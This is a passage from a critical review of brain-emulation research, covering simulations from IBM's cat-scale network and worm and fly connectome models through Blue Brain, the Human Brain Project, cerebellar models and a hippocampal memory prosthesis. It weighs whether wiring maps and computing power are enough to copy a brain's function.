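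IBM stood by its announcement. The summary had compared only the scale of the two networks and had called the neurons "phenomenological", meaning that they imitate a neuron's firing without simulating the mechanisms that produce it. Modha (2009), the project's leader, presented the run in *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter* as progress "toward creating a computer system that simulates the way the brain works". He also thought the run made a brain-inspired chip look feasible, and IBM later built one.

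Markram was right that the comparison would mislead people. A network of the right size need not have any of a cat's abilities, and few newspaper readers would have known what "phenomenological" meant. But his complaint about missing detail assumes that the detail matters, which remains an open question. A more damaging objection is that nobody had shown IBM's network doing anything a cat does. The same objection would apply equally to a network of highly detailed neurons.

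IBM was more careful about its claims in 2012, when it simulated a network with more neurons than the human brain. *human-scale neural network simulation*, a news item about the run, quotes the researchers as saying they had "not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain".

### What the human-sized networks do

CerebroSim has far more neurons than IBM's 2009 network but is open to the same objection. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into 19,968 small volumes and used scans to set the probability of a connection between each pair. That is at most 400 million measured numbers, or one for every 250,000 synapses. They generated the rest of the wiring with pseudo-random numbers. Two people with similar scans would get nearly the same model, even if one spoke only Chinese and the other only Spanish.

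Feng and colleagues left synaptic plasticity out of CerebroSim because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set the plasticity parameters across a whole brain. This is sensible, but it means the network can't learn from experience any structure that its random wiring lacks.

Feng and colleagues report firing patterns for 5,638 neurons from a region that processes touch, about one in every 15 million neurons in the model. In a version meant to represent a healthy brain, the neurons fire steadily, while in one meant to represent epilepsy, their firing is more irregular and clustered. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a loss of coordination between excitation and inhibition, but they don't test the difference against a patient's recordings. They also acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of such simulations and the signals that brain scanners measure.

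Lu's team adjusted their network to match a living brain's functional MRI signals, which track blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The simulated and measured signals had a correlation of more than 0.65 during a visual task. A correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variation, which is respectable for data this noisy, but some of the agreement must come from the fitting. Each measured signal also averages over a cube that holds, in the cortex, more than 800,000 neurons, so a good match is little evidence that the model reproduces the activity of any individual neuron.

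The full network has more than 10 trillion parameters, too many to adjust one by one, so Lu and colleagues fitted a network of 200 million neurons and drew the full network's parameters at random from the distributions they found. If a network with 1/430 of the neurons was enough to find those distributions, it's hard to see what the other 85.8 billion neurons contributed to the match with the scanner data.

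Igarashi, who had led the later of the two K computer runs, forecast when simulations would become more realistic in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (2025). He extrapolated trends in supercomputers and in methods for classifying cells, mapping their connections and recording their activity. He estimated that a cell-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could be possible around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044, and a human brain probably later than that. Lu's and Feng's networks have already reached human scale in number of neurons, but Igarashi's dates are later because he also considers when researchers will have the biological data. The methods for collecting those data would have to improve enormously before anyone could replace CerebroSim's random connections with measured ones.

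## Worm, fly and fish brains, where computing power is plentiful

Small animals let researchers test copying with the hardware limit removed. A fly brain has about 50 million synapses. A time-based simulation with the simplest neurons, at the rates used earlier for the human brain, would need

5 × 10⁷ synapses × 10,000 steps × 10 operations = 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This is a twentieth of the peak speed of one V100 chip, and the synapses would fit in about 0.6 gigabytes of memory. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 6,200 synapses and needs 8,000 times less. Schons points out that a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has. If computing power were the main obstacle to copying a brain, somebody would probably have copied the worm decades ago.

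### The worm

John White and colleagues published a map of the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, based on electron microscope images. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* explains that much of the wiring along the nerve cord was missing from this map, and that earlier attempts at a full diagram had assumed, without good reason, that some neurons were typical of others. Researchers have since filled in more of the wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten reconstructions from individual worms.

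Recording the worm's neurons is harder. According to Schons, the best recordings cover about half the neurons of a worm that is held still, and less than a third when it can move. A crawling worm's head is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, while the body twists into shapes that no current software can track. Schons uses these difficulties to answer critics who treat the lack of a worm emulation as evidence against brain emulation in general, since a larger animal can be easier to record. The answer is fair, but recording problems explain only part of the delay. When researchers tested nearly every neuron in the worm's head, the wiring turned out to be a poor guide to what the neurons did.

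Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used worms genetically modified so that their neurons fired in response to light and glowed when active. The researchers held each worm still, aimed a spot of light the size of a single neuron at one cell for up to half a second, and watched the rest of the head for a response. Every 30 seconds they moved to another cell. They identified the neurons by their coloured labels, so they could combine results from 113 worms. The atlas covers 186 of the head's 188 neurons and 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those possible.

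Only 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable signal from one neuron to the other. Many pairs with a direct connection in the wiring diagram reliably showed no response.

A signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, so Randi's team used the wiring to build a simulation that included every path. They set the strength of each connection from the anatomy, inferred from gene activity whether it excited or inhibited, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. Across all pairs, however, the predictions had an R² below zero, meaning they were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

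The team then used a program to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The match improved but was still poor. This suggests that adjusting the weights of a wiring-based model may not be enough to repair it, although the fit relied on simplifying assumptions.

Neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act outside the synapses, account for some of what the wiring missed. For example, the neuron AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but a neuropeptide makes it excite AIY instead. In 18 mutant worms that mostly lacked this kind of signalling, predictions from the wiring matched the responses somewhat better, though still badly.

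Some of these signals also acted in under a second. Carlsmith's argument that neuromodulators add little computation relies on most of them being slow, so this study seems to weaken it slightly. The extra arithmetic hardly matters in a worm, and the difficulty is finding out which cells release each molecule and which can detect it.

Part of the mismatch may come from the experiment. The worms were immobilised and less active than normal ones, and responses varied between trials and between animals. Even so, the atlas predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. Someone copying a brain could therefore measure how signals spread instead of inferring it from the wiring, and would need no theory of what the neurons are for to do so.

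In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published a closed-loop model of the worm, in which a simulated brain moves a simulated body and the movement changes what the brain senses. They gave the neurons realistic shapes, connected them using the connectome, and used recordings to set the network's activity. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive target, as living worms do. This is an achievement, but many different networks could steer a body towards food, so the behaviour doesn't show that the model works the way the worm's brain does.

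*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a harder test of a newer model, which covers a small group of neurons that control crawling. The test stimulates each simulated neuron in turn and compares the results with the matching part of Randi's atlas. Without stimulation, the model settles into a state in which the neurons for forward crawling are more active than those for reversing. A model that passes such tests for the whole nervous system would be a much stronger candidate for an emulation than one that only crawls convincingly.

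### A fly brain built from its wiring

In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model with very few additions. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

wᵢⱼ = sᵢ × nᵢⱼ × w₀

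where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between them, sᵢ is +1 if neuron i excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and w₀ is the same everywhere. The signs come from software that infers each neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images.

When Shiu's team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons to simulate a taste of sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that control feeding. Similarly, activating the touch neurons of the antennae set off the circuit for antennal grooming. The team also used the model to predict which neurons would trigger feeding movements, then tested the predictions by activating those neurons in living flies. According to Schons, the firing in the model matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

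This is the best evidence so far for brute-force simulation. The team got the model to feed without adjusting individual connections or needing a theory of how the feeding circuit works. They did need to know which neurons detect sugar and which move the mouthparts, so that they could stimulate the first group and check the second for a response.

The worm and fly results can be reconciled because the studies asked different questions. Shiu's team mostly asked which neurons respond to a strong, well-defined input, while Randi's team asked how strongly every neuron affects every other. The worm's wiring also gave some indication of where the large responses would be, so wiring may be enough to identify a brain's main pathways but not to predict the activity along them.

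Shiu's model has no flight, courtship song or learning, and Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silenced to keep it from interfering with feeding. The model also doesn't account for hunger, whereas a living fly responds differently to sugar when it has just eaten. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for calling a model an emulation includes representing the diversity of cell types. Shiu's model doesn't meet this standard, because all its neurons follow one equation with the same properties.

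### Wiring plus a task

The fly vision model of Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) shows another way to fill in what a connectome omits. It covers 64 cell types in the motion-detection pathways. The team fixed the wiring but left the properties of the neurons and synapses unknown, then used deep learning to train the network to detect motion in video.

The team used no recordings of neurons in this training, but the trained network's neurons still behaved much like the real ones in published recordings. The task had supplied information that the wiring left out. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay on later fly models, says the network matched recordings across dozens of experiments.

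Because the network had to be trained, the result doesn't fully support either side. The modellers did not know how the circuit detects motion, and the wiring helped them get the answer without reverse-engineering it. But they did need to know what the circuit is for, which is part of Marr's top level of understanding, because otherwise they would have had nothing to train the network on. The method should therefore work best for regions whose function is already fairly clear.

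The result is also a model of a typical fly rather than a particular one. As the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out, the team built the network from a circuit template based on many repeated units of the visual system.

### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a simulated fly walking around a sandpit, cleaning dust off itself and eating banana, beside a display of flickering neurons. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), the company's chief executive, Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal". Two days later the company published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026).

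The system combines existing models in a loop. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and software then converts the activity of a few selected output neurons into commands such as "turn" or "groom". The simulated body carries these out for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats.

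| Part | Origin |
| --- | --- |
| Connections in the brain | FlyWire connectome |
| Neurons | One simple equation for all of them |
| Links from the virtual world to sensory neurons | Known pathways, with strengths set by hand |
| Visual activity | Lappalainen's trained model, with little effect on behaviour |
| Links from brain to body | A handful of output neurons, with effects set by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
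| Body | X-ray scan of a fly, with 87 joints |
| Learning | None |

The connectome therefore helps choose an action but does not produce the movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps. Eon's model omits these neurons. The company compares its few output neurons to a steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict a car's path without simulating the engine. This comparison overstates how complete the model's link between brain and body is, because a fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and they work in groups.

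Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining what it measured. A reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour at university could not work out what the figure meant, and Eon's technical account does not define it. The figure therefore doesn't show that the simulated fly behaves like a living one 91% of the time. Andregg acknowledged that the model has no plasticity and can't form long-term memories.

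*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would make a nearly identical video. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, adds that a body with built-in walking routines can turn even badly timed brain signals into a plausible step. Both criticisms are right about the video, but they don't count against Shiu's original model, because researchers had tested its predictions in living flies without using a simulated body.

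A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem by connecting a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. The team trained an additional artificial network to convert signals from the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the hybrid walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the Lappalainen model, told the publication that a random network connected to the fly body in Eon's way might make it walk too.

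The obvious control is to shuffle the simulated fly's connections and see whether its behaviour gets worse. An even better test would be to look at activity inside the simulated brain. In living flies, a group of neurons tracks which way the fly is facing, and the Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether the same happens in a simulated fly.

Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the system is not "a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. (He co-authored Zanichelli's report and holds equity in Eon.) In its technical account, Eon likewise warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

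### Flies that play video games

The brain map that Eon used left out the nerve cord, but a newer map covers the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons. Janelia unveiled it in October 2025 (*Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system*), and Januszewski and Jain announced the published version in September 2026 (*A connectomics milestone*). Modellers can now follow a path from the eyes through the brain to the neurons that drive the legs, and could try replacing Eon's trained walking routines with the fly's own circuits.

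Programmers found other uses for the connectome within days. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that they were training it to play Doom and Super Mario 64. Bentley (2026) also mentioned the rhythm game Beat Saber in *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly*. In the Doom project, each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, according to Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026).

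In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined how such projects worked and found that most of those whose source he could locate did not demonstrate a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it had been overtrained on one song and did not work on others. It made little use of its visual input, so it had more or less memorised the moves.

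These projects show that the map is easy to download and that a modern computer can run a network of its size. They are poor tests of whether the simulation copies the fly's brain accurately, even when it plays Doom well. A simulated 6502 chip running Donkey Kong can be checked against the real chip, but a living fly can't play Doom, so there is no correct performance to compare the copy with. Good play mainly reflects the training that the programmers added.

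### Forecasting a fish's brain

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can record most of their brain at once. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) used this to create a standard test, *ZAPBench*. They recorded 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old fish for about two hours. The fish could move its tail but not its head, and the moving patterns projected beneath it responded to its attempts to swim. It saw nine kinds of scene, including flashes, drifting stripes and darkness.

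A model receives either 4 or 256 frames of this activity and has to predict the next 32, which is about half a minute. For each number of steps ahead, the score is the average error per neuron:

error = (1/N) Σ |predicted activity − recorded activity|

where N is the number of neurons, and the result is averaged over all the test periods. Lower is better. Most neurons change little from one frame to the next, so even a lazy forecast gets a low error. Lueckmann's team therefore compared every model with two simple rules. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other repeats the neuron's usual response to the scene the fish is watching.

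Most models beat the simple rules, but not always by much. Given only 4 frames, just 53 of 120 runs beat the second rule when predicting 32 steps ahead. The best model in that setting was a neural network that worked directly on the three-dimensional video instead of on a separate activity trace for each neuron.

By February 2026, the lowest error for predicting the fish's brain activity one step ahead from 4 frames was 0.0182. *Aster* (2026) reports that the best human-designed model took 36 hours on 16 A100 graphics chips to reach that error. Aster, an AI system that writes and improves programs by itself, matched it with 190 times less computation. Nobody knows how much lower the error could go, because the brain is partly random and the fish also responds to smells, sounds and other things the experimenters did not control.

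None of this yet tests brute-force simulation. The models are digital twins, with no parts that correspond to synapses. Lueckmann and colleagues found no clear benefit from combining information across neurons in the models that work on activity traces, and with 256 frames a model that looked only at each neuron's own past did about as well as the rest. An emulation would instead predict activity almost entirely from how neurons affect one another. The recording, at about one frame every 0.9 seconds, is also too slow to show whether a model gets individual spikes right.

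A more relevant test may come soon, because the researchers also preserved and scanned the brain of the same fish. In 1979 Francis Crick gave the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons as an example of asking for the impossible. A larval zebrafish's brain is only about a twelfth of that volume, but *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (Chen, 2026) reports that the team can now look up both the activity and the connections of most of its neurons.

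The map is still a draft. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* estimates that it contains about 140,000 neurons and that correcting it will take around 35 person-years. Laboratories can already request the data if they agree not to submit papers using it before December 2027. If models that include the wiring then predict this fish's activity better than models without it, that would be direct evidence that the connections carry usable information about a whole vertebrate brain. If they don't, the problem found in the worm probably isn't limited to worms.

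### What a connectome costs

Connectomes have become much cheaper per neuron, mainly because software now does most of the tracing. The table combines published figures with simple multiplication.

| Connectome | Neurons | Cost per neuron | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm, original map | about 300 | $16,500 | $5 million |
| Fly, partial map of 2020 | 25,000 | $1,600 | $40 million |
| Larval zebrafish | 140,000 | about $100 | $14 million |
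| Mouse, 2023 estimate | 70 million | $100–300 | $7–21 billion |
| Mouse, Schons's estimate | 70 million | $1.40 | $100 million |
| Human, at Schons's price per volume | 86 billion | $3–4 | $220–360 billion |

The costs per neuron for the worm and the fish come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The total cost for the fly, and the 12 years the work took, come from ZME Science (2020). Schons's mouse figure is a projection that relies on new methods working at a scale nobody has tried. The human figure extrapolates further, on the assumption that a cubic millimetre of brain would cost the same to map in humans as in mice. Images of a whole human brain would take up 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes), at least 2,000 times as much as for a mouse. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

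These sums pay only for mapping the wiring, and work on the worm shows how much a wiring map can leave out. Randi's method of stimulating neurons and recording the response supplies some of the missing information, but it scales badly. At one neuron every 30 seconds, stimulating each neuron once would take 49 days for a fly, 67 years for a mouse and 82,000 years for a human.

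## Simulating regions of the mammalian brain

Nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain, so researchers who want to simulate one mostly work on a single region at a time. A region has a recognisable function, such as timing a blink or storing a memory, which a working copy should be able to perform. So far, models assembled from a region's parts have reproduced much of its electrical activity but not its function. Some other models do perform part of a region's function, but researchers built these by starting from a theory of the region or by fitting a program to recordings of its inputs and outputs.

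### A column of rat cortex

Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to model the cortex from the bottom up. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) presented the project's best-known result, a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, in the area that handles touch from the hind leg. The model has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, and every neuron is a compartment model with realistic branches and up to 13 kinds of ion channel.

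There was no wiring diagram of this tissue. Markram's team thought they could manage without one because the properties of brain tissue constrain one another, so a few measurements might determine many others. The table shows how much they had to infer.

| Ingredient | What the team had | How they filled in the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron shapes | 1,009 traced neurons | Repaired branches cut during slicing, then made copies with slightly different angles and lengths |
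| Firing behaviour | Recordings from over 3,900 neurons | Fitted the ion channels of example neurons and transferred the values to others of the same type |
| Wiring | Typical spacing of synapses along axons, and typical number per connected pair | Applied a rule to places where axons and dendrites came close |
| Synaptic strength | Measurements for a handful of connection types | Used averages for broad classes, such as all connections between excitatory cells |

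The team wired the virtual neurons by deleting excess contacts. Once the neurons were in their layers, a program found about 638 million spots where one cell's axon came close to another's dendrite, far more than the number of synapses in real tissue. The program deleted some of these contacts at random, then disconnected pairs of neurons that had too few left, because connected neurons in the cortex usually share several synapses. It then disconnected more pairs until the spacing of contacts along each axon was right. About 6% of the original contacts remained.

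The team also estimated how many synapses arrive from outside the column, which brought the total to 184 million. A separate count with an electron microscope gave 182 million. The two figures agree largely because the team had assumed a realistic density of synapses along the dendrites. The match confirms the number of synapses but not which neurons they connect. The result is a plausible column of rat cortex rather than a copy of one from a particular rat.

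The model's activity was more impressive. When the team excited all the neurons steadily, the network produced slow bursts that nobody had programmed. In a larger virtual slice of 139,834 neurons, the bursts came about once a second, as they do in real slices of cortex. Calcium makes synapses release transmitter more readily, and experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as a living brain has. When the team lowered the model's calcium to the natural level, irregular firing replaced the bursts. The team tested real slices with electrodes and saw the same change.

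This is good evidence for the copying view, because rules about single synapses correctly predicted a change in the behaviour of the whole network. Markram and colleagues stress that they did this "without parameter tuning", which is true of the network but not of its components. The published synaptic strengths made the simulated responses too weak, so they raised those strengths about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones.

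The result may not have needed so much detail. Christof Koch and Michael Buice of the Allen Institute pointed out in 2015 that the network's excitability depended heavily on simple empirical rules for transmitter release, which the modellers had put in directly. Much smaller models also produce lifelike rhythms. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* describes an earlier simulated column of only 3,560 neurons that generated fast gamma rhythms, the bursts called sleep spindles, and epileptic activity. Its makers considered it an extremely preliminary step towards understanding how a brain learns or processes information.

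Markram's column had no task to perform. The team imitated a touch by sending artificial volleys of spikes into it from a simulated thalamus. They based the layout of the thalamic fibres on data from a different area, which handles the whiskers. They could then watch activity spread through the column, but its output was not connected to anything. About 80% of the synapses on its neurons should carry signals from outside the column, and the team replaced most of these signals with a steady current. The model also left out lasting plasticity, so it could not have learned to use better input. A column cut off from the rest of the brain may be unable to do anything useful even if every part is correct, so its lack of function is hard to interpret.

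Building the model exposed errors in the data. Published counts of neurons in this part of the cortex varied by a factor of two, and even the highest was too low to account for the number of synapses. The team recounted and found about 109,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. A researcher studying one property at a time could easily have missed the contradiction, so trying to build a region can be useful even if the model never performs the region's function.

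### Larger pieces of cortex

Later Blue Brain models covered more tissue. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* describes a model of seven columns joined in a hexagonal pattern, with about 220,000 neurons in all. The researchers used the model to calculate what a camera would record if the tissue contained a dye that responds to voltage. The project later modelled eight touch areas of the rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses.

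The extra size has not obviously helped. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026), a review of a decade of neuroscience, cites the journal eLife's assessment of a recent paper from this line of work. The journal called the results solid but thought the researchers could probably have got them from a far smaller piece of the model. The same doubt applies to the Fugaku simulation of mouse cortex, which has 9 million detailed neurons.

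Detailed models are also slow to experiment with. According to Bossard and colleagues, one detailed model of the rat's touch cortex takes about six days on a cluster with 120 processors to simulate 10 minutes of activity, roughly 860 times slower than real time. They also describe a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex, with millions of neurons and long-range connections estimated from brain scans. Simulating ten seconds of its activity takes around 200 core-hours, or a quarter of an hour on its 768-core machine. A single run is practical, but fitting a model to a person might take thousands.

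### The Human Brain Project

Markram wanted to simulate much more than a column. In 2009 he told a TED audience that, if Blue Brain succeeded, he would send a hologram of a simulated brain to speak to them in ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of two long-term research programmes and promised it €1 billion. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that Markram expected to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

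Many neuroscientists thought this absurd. Peter Dayan, a theorist then at University College London, considered a simulation on that scale radically premature. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, complained that the project's researchers had no idea how to get such a large system to learn. His complaint applies equally to Markram's column and to most of the human-sized networks built since.

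In 2014 Markram and the Human Brain Project's two other leaders cut a large part of its research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest to the European Commission. Writing in Nature that September, Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent argued that the project was turning into an expensive exercise in managing databases and developing computers, though the public had been led to expect knowledge of how the brain works. A committee of outside specialists told the project to sharpen its goals and bring cognitive neuroscience back. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace its three leaders with a larger group.

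After that, the project mostly built tools and collected data. Its scientists mapped about 200 brain areas and modelled the wiring of CA1, a part of the hippocampus. The CA1 model has 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. The scientists also made simplified models of individual patients' brains, which a trial with 356 people in France tested as a guide to epilepsy surgery. The project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It had received €607 million, and the European Commission counts 155 participating organisations in 19 countries.

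The Human Brain Project judged its own approach "highly successful", citing its digital tools and shared data. Frégnac, a former member, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Both assessments can be right, because the project abandoned its original goal early and did better at the goals that replaced it.

For the same reason, the project was a poor test of brute force. Mineault thinks its main scientific mistake was to concentrate on computation, when tools for measuring much of the subcellular detail did not exist and the project never planned to build them. The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini objected in 2014 that simulating such details, most of them unknown, was unlikely to reveal what a circuit computes. An advocate of copying can answer that the copy never had to reveal the computation, but it still needed the details, which the project had no way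 to get.

The quarrel over the Human Brain Project was also about power. Tara Mahfoud, a sociologist at the University of Essex, followed the project from 2014 to 2023 and spent six months in Markram's laboratory. Mahfoud (2021) concluded from over 40 interviews in the first few years that arguments over how to build brain models had become tied to arguments over how to govern scientists. Some participants wanted a single unified model and others wanted many different ones, much as Europeans disagree about how unified Europe should be. In *A postmortem of the Human Brain Project*, an excerpt from her book *A Brain for Europe*, Mahfoud (2026) presents the project as a conflict between the variety of neuroscience and the ambition to unify it. Markram blamed the revolt on colleagues who were not ready to unite behind one vision. A better-managed project might therefore have got further, though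 it would have faced the same shortage of data.

### The cerebellum

Models of the cerebellum have been more successful at reproducing its behavior. This region helps time and correct movements. Its neurons form one fairly regular circuit repeated many times, and for over half a century researchers have had a theory of what that circuit does.

David Marr proposed the theory in 1969, well before his work on vision, and James Albus proposed a similar one in 1971. Signals about the current situation reach a huge number of tiny granule cells, which turn similar situations into distinguishable patterns of activity. Each Purkinje cell, the output cell of the cerebellar cortex, listens to more than 100,000 granule cells. It also receives one powerful fibre, called a climbing fibre, which reports errors. In Albus's version, which experiments by Masao Ito later supported, synapses that are active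 around the time of an error become weaker. A simple form of the rule is

Δwᵢ = −η xᵢ e

where wᵢ is the strength of the synapse from granule cell i, xᵢ is that cell's recent activity, e is the error signal and η sets the speed of learning.

An experiment on blinking shows how this can produce a well-timed movement. An animal hears a tone and feels a puff of air in its eye, for example half a second later. After many repetitions, it learns to close the eye just before the puff. Different granule cells fire at different moments after the tone. The puff triggers the climbing fibre, which weakens the synapses that were active just before the puff. The Purkinje cell then falls silent at about that point after the tone. Purkinje cells normally hold back the neurons that drive the blink, so their silence lets the eyelid close at the right time.

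In 2000 Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and colleagues simulated this circuit and found that it learned to blink with realistic timing. The simulation also predicted an unusual pattern of blinks after damage to part of the cerebellar cortex, and the team confirmed this prediction by making small lesions in animals. A model that correctly predicts the effects of damage is more likely to produce its behavior the way the brain does.

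Tadashi Yamazaki and Jun Igarashi later built a version with more than 100,000 neurons that ran in real time on a graphics chip. It reproduced the blink experiment and controlled a robot that learned when to swing a bat at a flying ball. The model thus did something useful outside the laboratory task that inspired it, which no detailed model of cortex had done.

In 2020 Hiroshi Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki simulated a cerebellum of human size, with 68 billion spiking neurons, on Japan's K computer. They tested it on the reflex by which the eyes follow a moving scene, and the network produced patterns of activity like those seen in animals. It ran 578 times slower than real time, so an hour of practice would take 24 days. This made it much less suitable for learning than the model on a single graphics chip. The run showed that the hardware could hold a cerebellum's worth of simple neurons,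 but not that having several hundred thousand times as many neurons as the smaller model let it do anything new.

These models relied on a good deal of prior understanding. The modellers knew which fibres carry the error signal, at which synapses learning should happen and what the output should achieve, and they gave the network inputs and errors to match. They could use very simple neurons because they knew from theory which features mattered. However, they did not have to set the synaptic strengths by hand, since the learning rule determined them. The models support the view that principles should come first, at least for a region as regular as the cerebellum.

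But Marr and Albus could devise their theories partly because anatomists had already described the circuit in detail. One error-carrying fibre is separate from a vast number of ordinary inputs, which strongly suggested that the fibre provides a teaching signal. The cortex has no equally obvious arrangement, so a better map of it might not suggest a theory as readily.

### A memory prosthesis for the hippocampus

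A modeller can also simulate a region without understanding it by recording its inputs and outputs, then fitting a program that computes the outputs from the inputs. Unlike a copy of the region's parts, this program doesn't need components that correspond to neurons, synapses or channels, so the modeller can build it without a wiring diagram or rules for cells. The recordings must cover the situations in which people will use the model.

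Theodore Berger at the University of Southern California took this approach to the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. He worked with Robert Hampson, Sam Deadwyler and others at Wake Forest University. Their aim was a device that could stand in for a damaged stretch of the hippocampus, in which signals pass from an area called CA3 to the area CA1. The team recorded neurons in both areas and fitted a model that predicts the spikes of a CA1 neuron from recent spikes in CA3. Its core can be written in simplified form as

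u(t) = k₀ + Σ kᵢ(τ) xᵢ(t − τ) + Σ kᵢⱼ(τ, σ) xᵢ(t − τ) xⱼ(t − σ)

Here xᵢ is 1 when CA3 neuron i fires and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over the recorded neurons and the recent past. The first sum adds up the effects of single spikes, and the second accounts for pairs of spikes that reinforce or cancel each other. The model predicts a spike in the CA1 neuron when u, plus some noise, crosses a threshold. A computer fits the k values to the recordings, and none of them represents a specific biological part or process.

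In 2011 the team tested the method in rats that had to remember which of two levers they had just pressed. A drug that disrupted activity in the hippocampus impaired the rats' memory, and electrically stimulating CA1 with the patterns the model predicted restored it.

Hampson's team reported the first human results in 2018. The participants were people with epilepsy whose doctors had already implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Each participant saw an image, waited while the screen went blank, and tried to pick the same image out of several. The team fitted a model to each person's recordings and, in later trials, stimulated CA1 with the pattern that the model associated with successful memory while the person was looking at the image. Short-term memory improved by 37% over baseline. In a second test, participants tried to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75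 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved their performance by 35%.

These are large gains, but the group was small and the patients' hippocampus was still working. The device strengthened a signal that the region was already producing, which is easier than replacing the region. A 2024 follow-up with 14 patients gave more mixed results. It used fixed patterns meant to help people remember particular kinds of image, such as animals or buildings. Performance changed significantly in about 22% of patient-category combinations, with improvements almost twice as common as declines.

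Even so, the prosthesis comes closer to doing the job of a mammalian brain region than any detailed simulation of cortex has, and it needs very little computing. The team knew roughly where memories form and which way the signals travel, but not what the signal patterns meant. So they had to fit the model separately to each patient, and they have little reason to expect it to work for memories unlike those in the task.

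### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

Eric Wang and colleagues took fitting much further with their digital twin of the mouse visual cortex. They used 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching films. These included hours of action movies, according to *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, a podcast from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute. Action movies suit the purpose because they contain a lot of movement, to which mouse vision is sensitive.

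The twin has four parts. One calculates what reached the mouse's eye, given where the eye was pointing. Another processes the animal's running speed and pupil size, which reflect how alert it is. A large central network converts the film and this information into visual features, and a final stage combines the features to predict each neuron's activity. After training the central network on the eight mice, the team froze it. They could then model a new mouse with relatively little data, because only the other parts needed fitting. This suggests the network had captured something mouse brains share.

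The twin also accurately predicted the neurons' responses to kinds of stimuli that were absent from its training data, including drifting patterns, moving dots and visual noise. This matters because the usual worry about a simulation in the narrow sense is that it will fail in unfamiliar situations. Varied training data can evidently extend the range in which such a model works. But all the new stimuli were still visual and shown to the mouse on a screen. Damage to the circuit, a drug or a week of learning would be a more fundamental departure from the training conditions.

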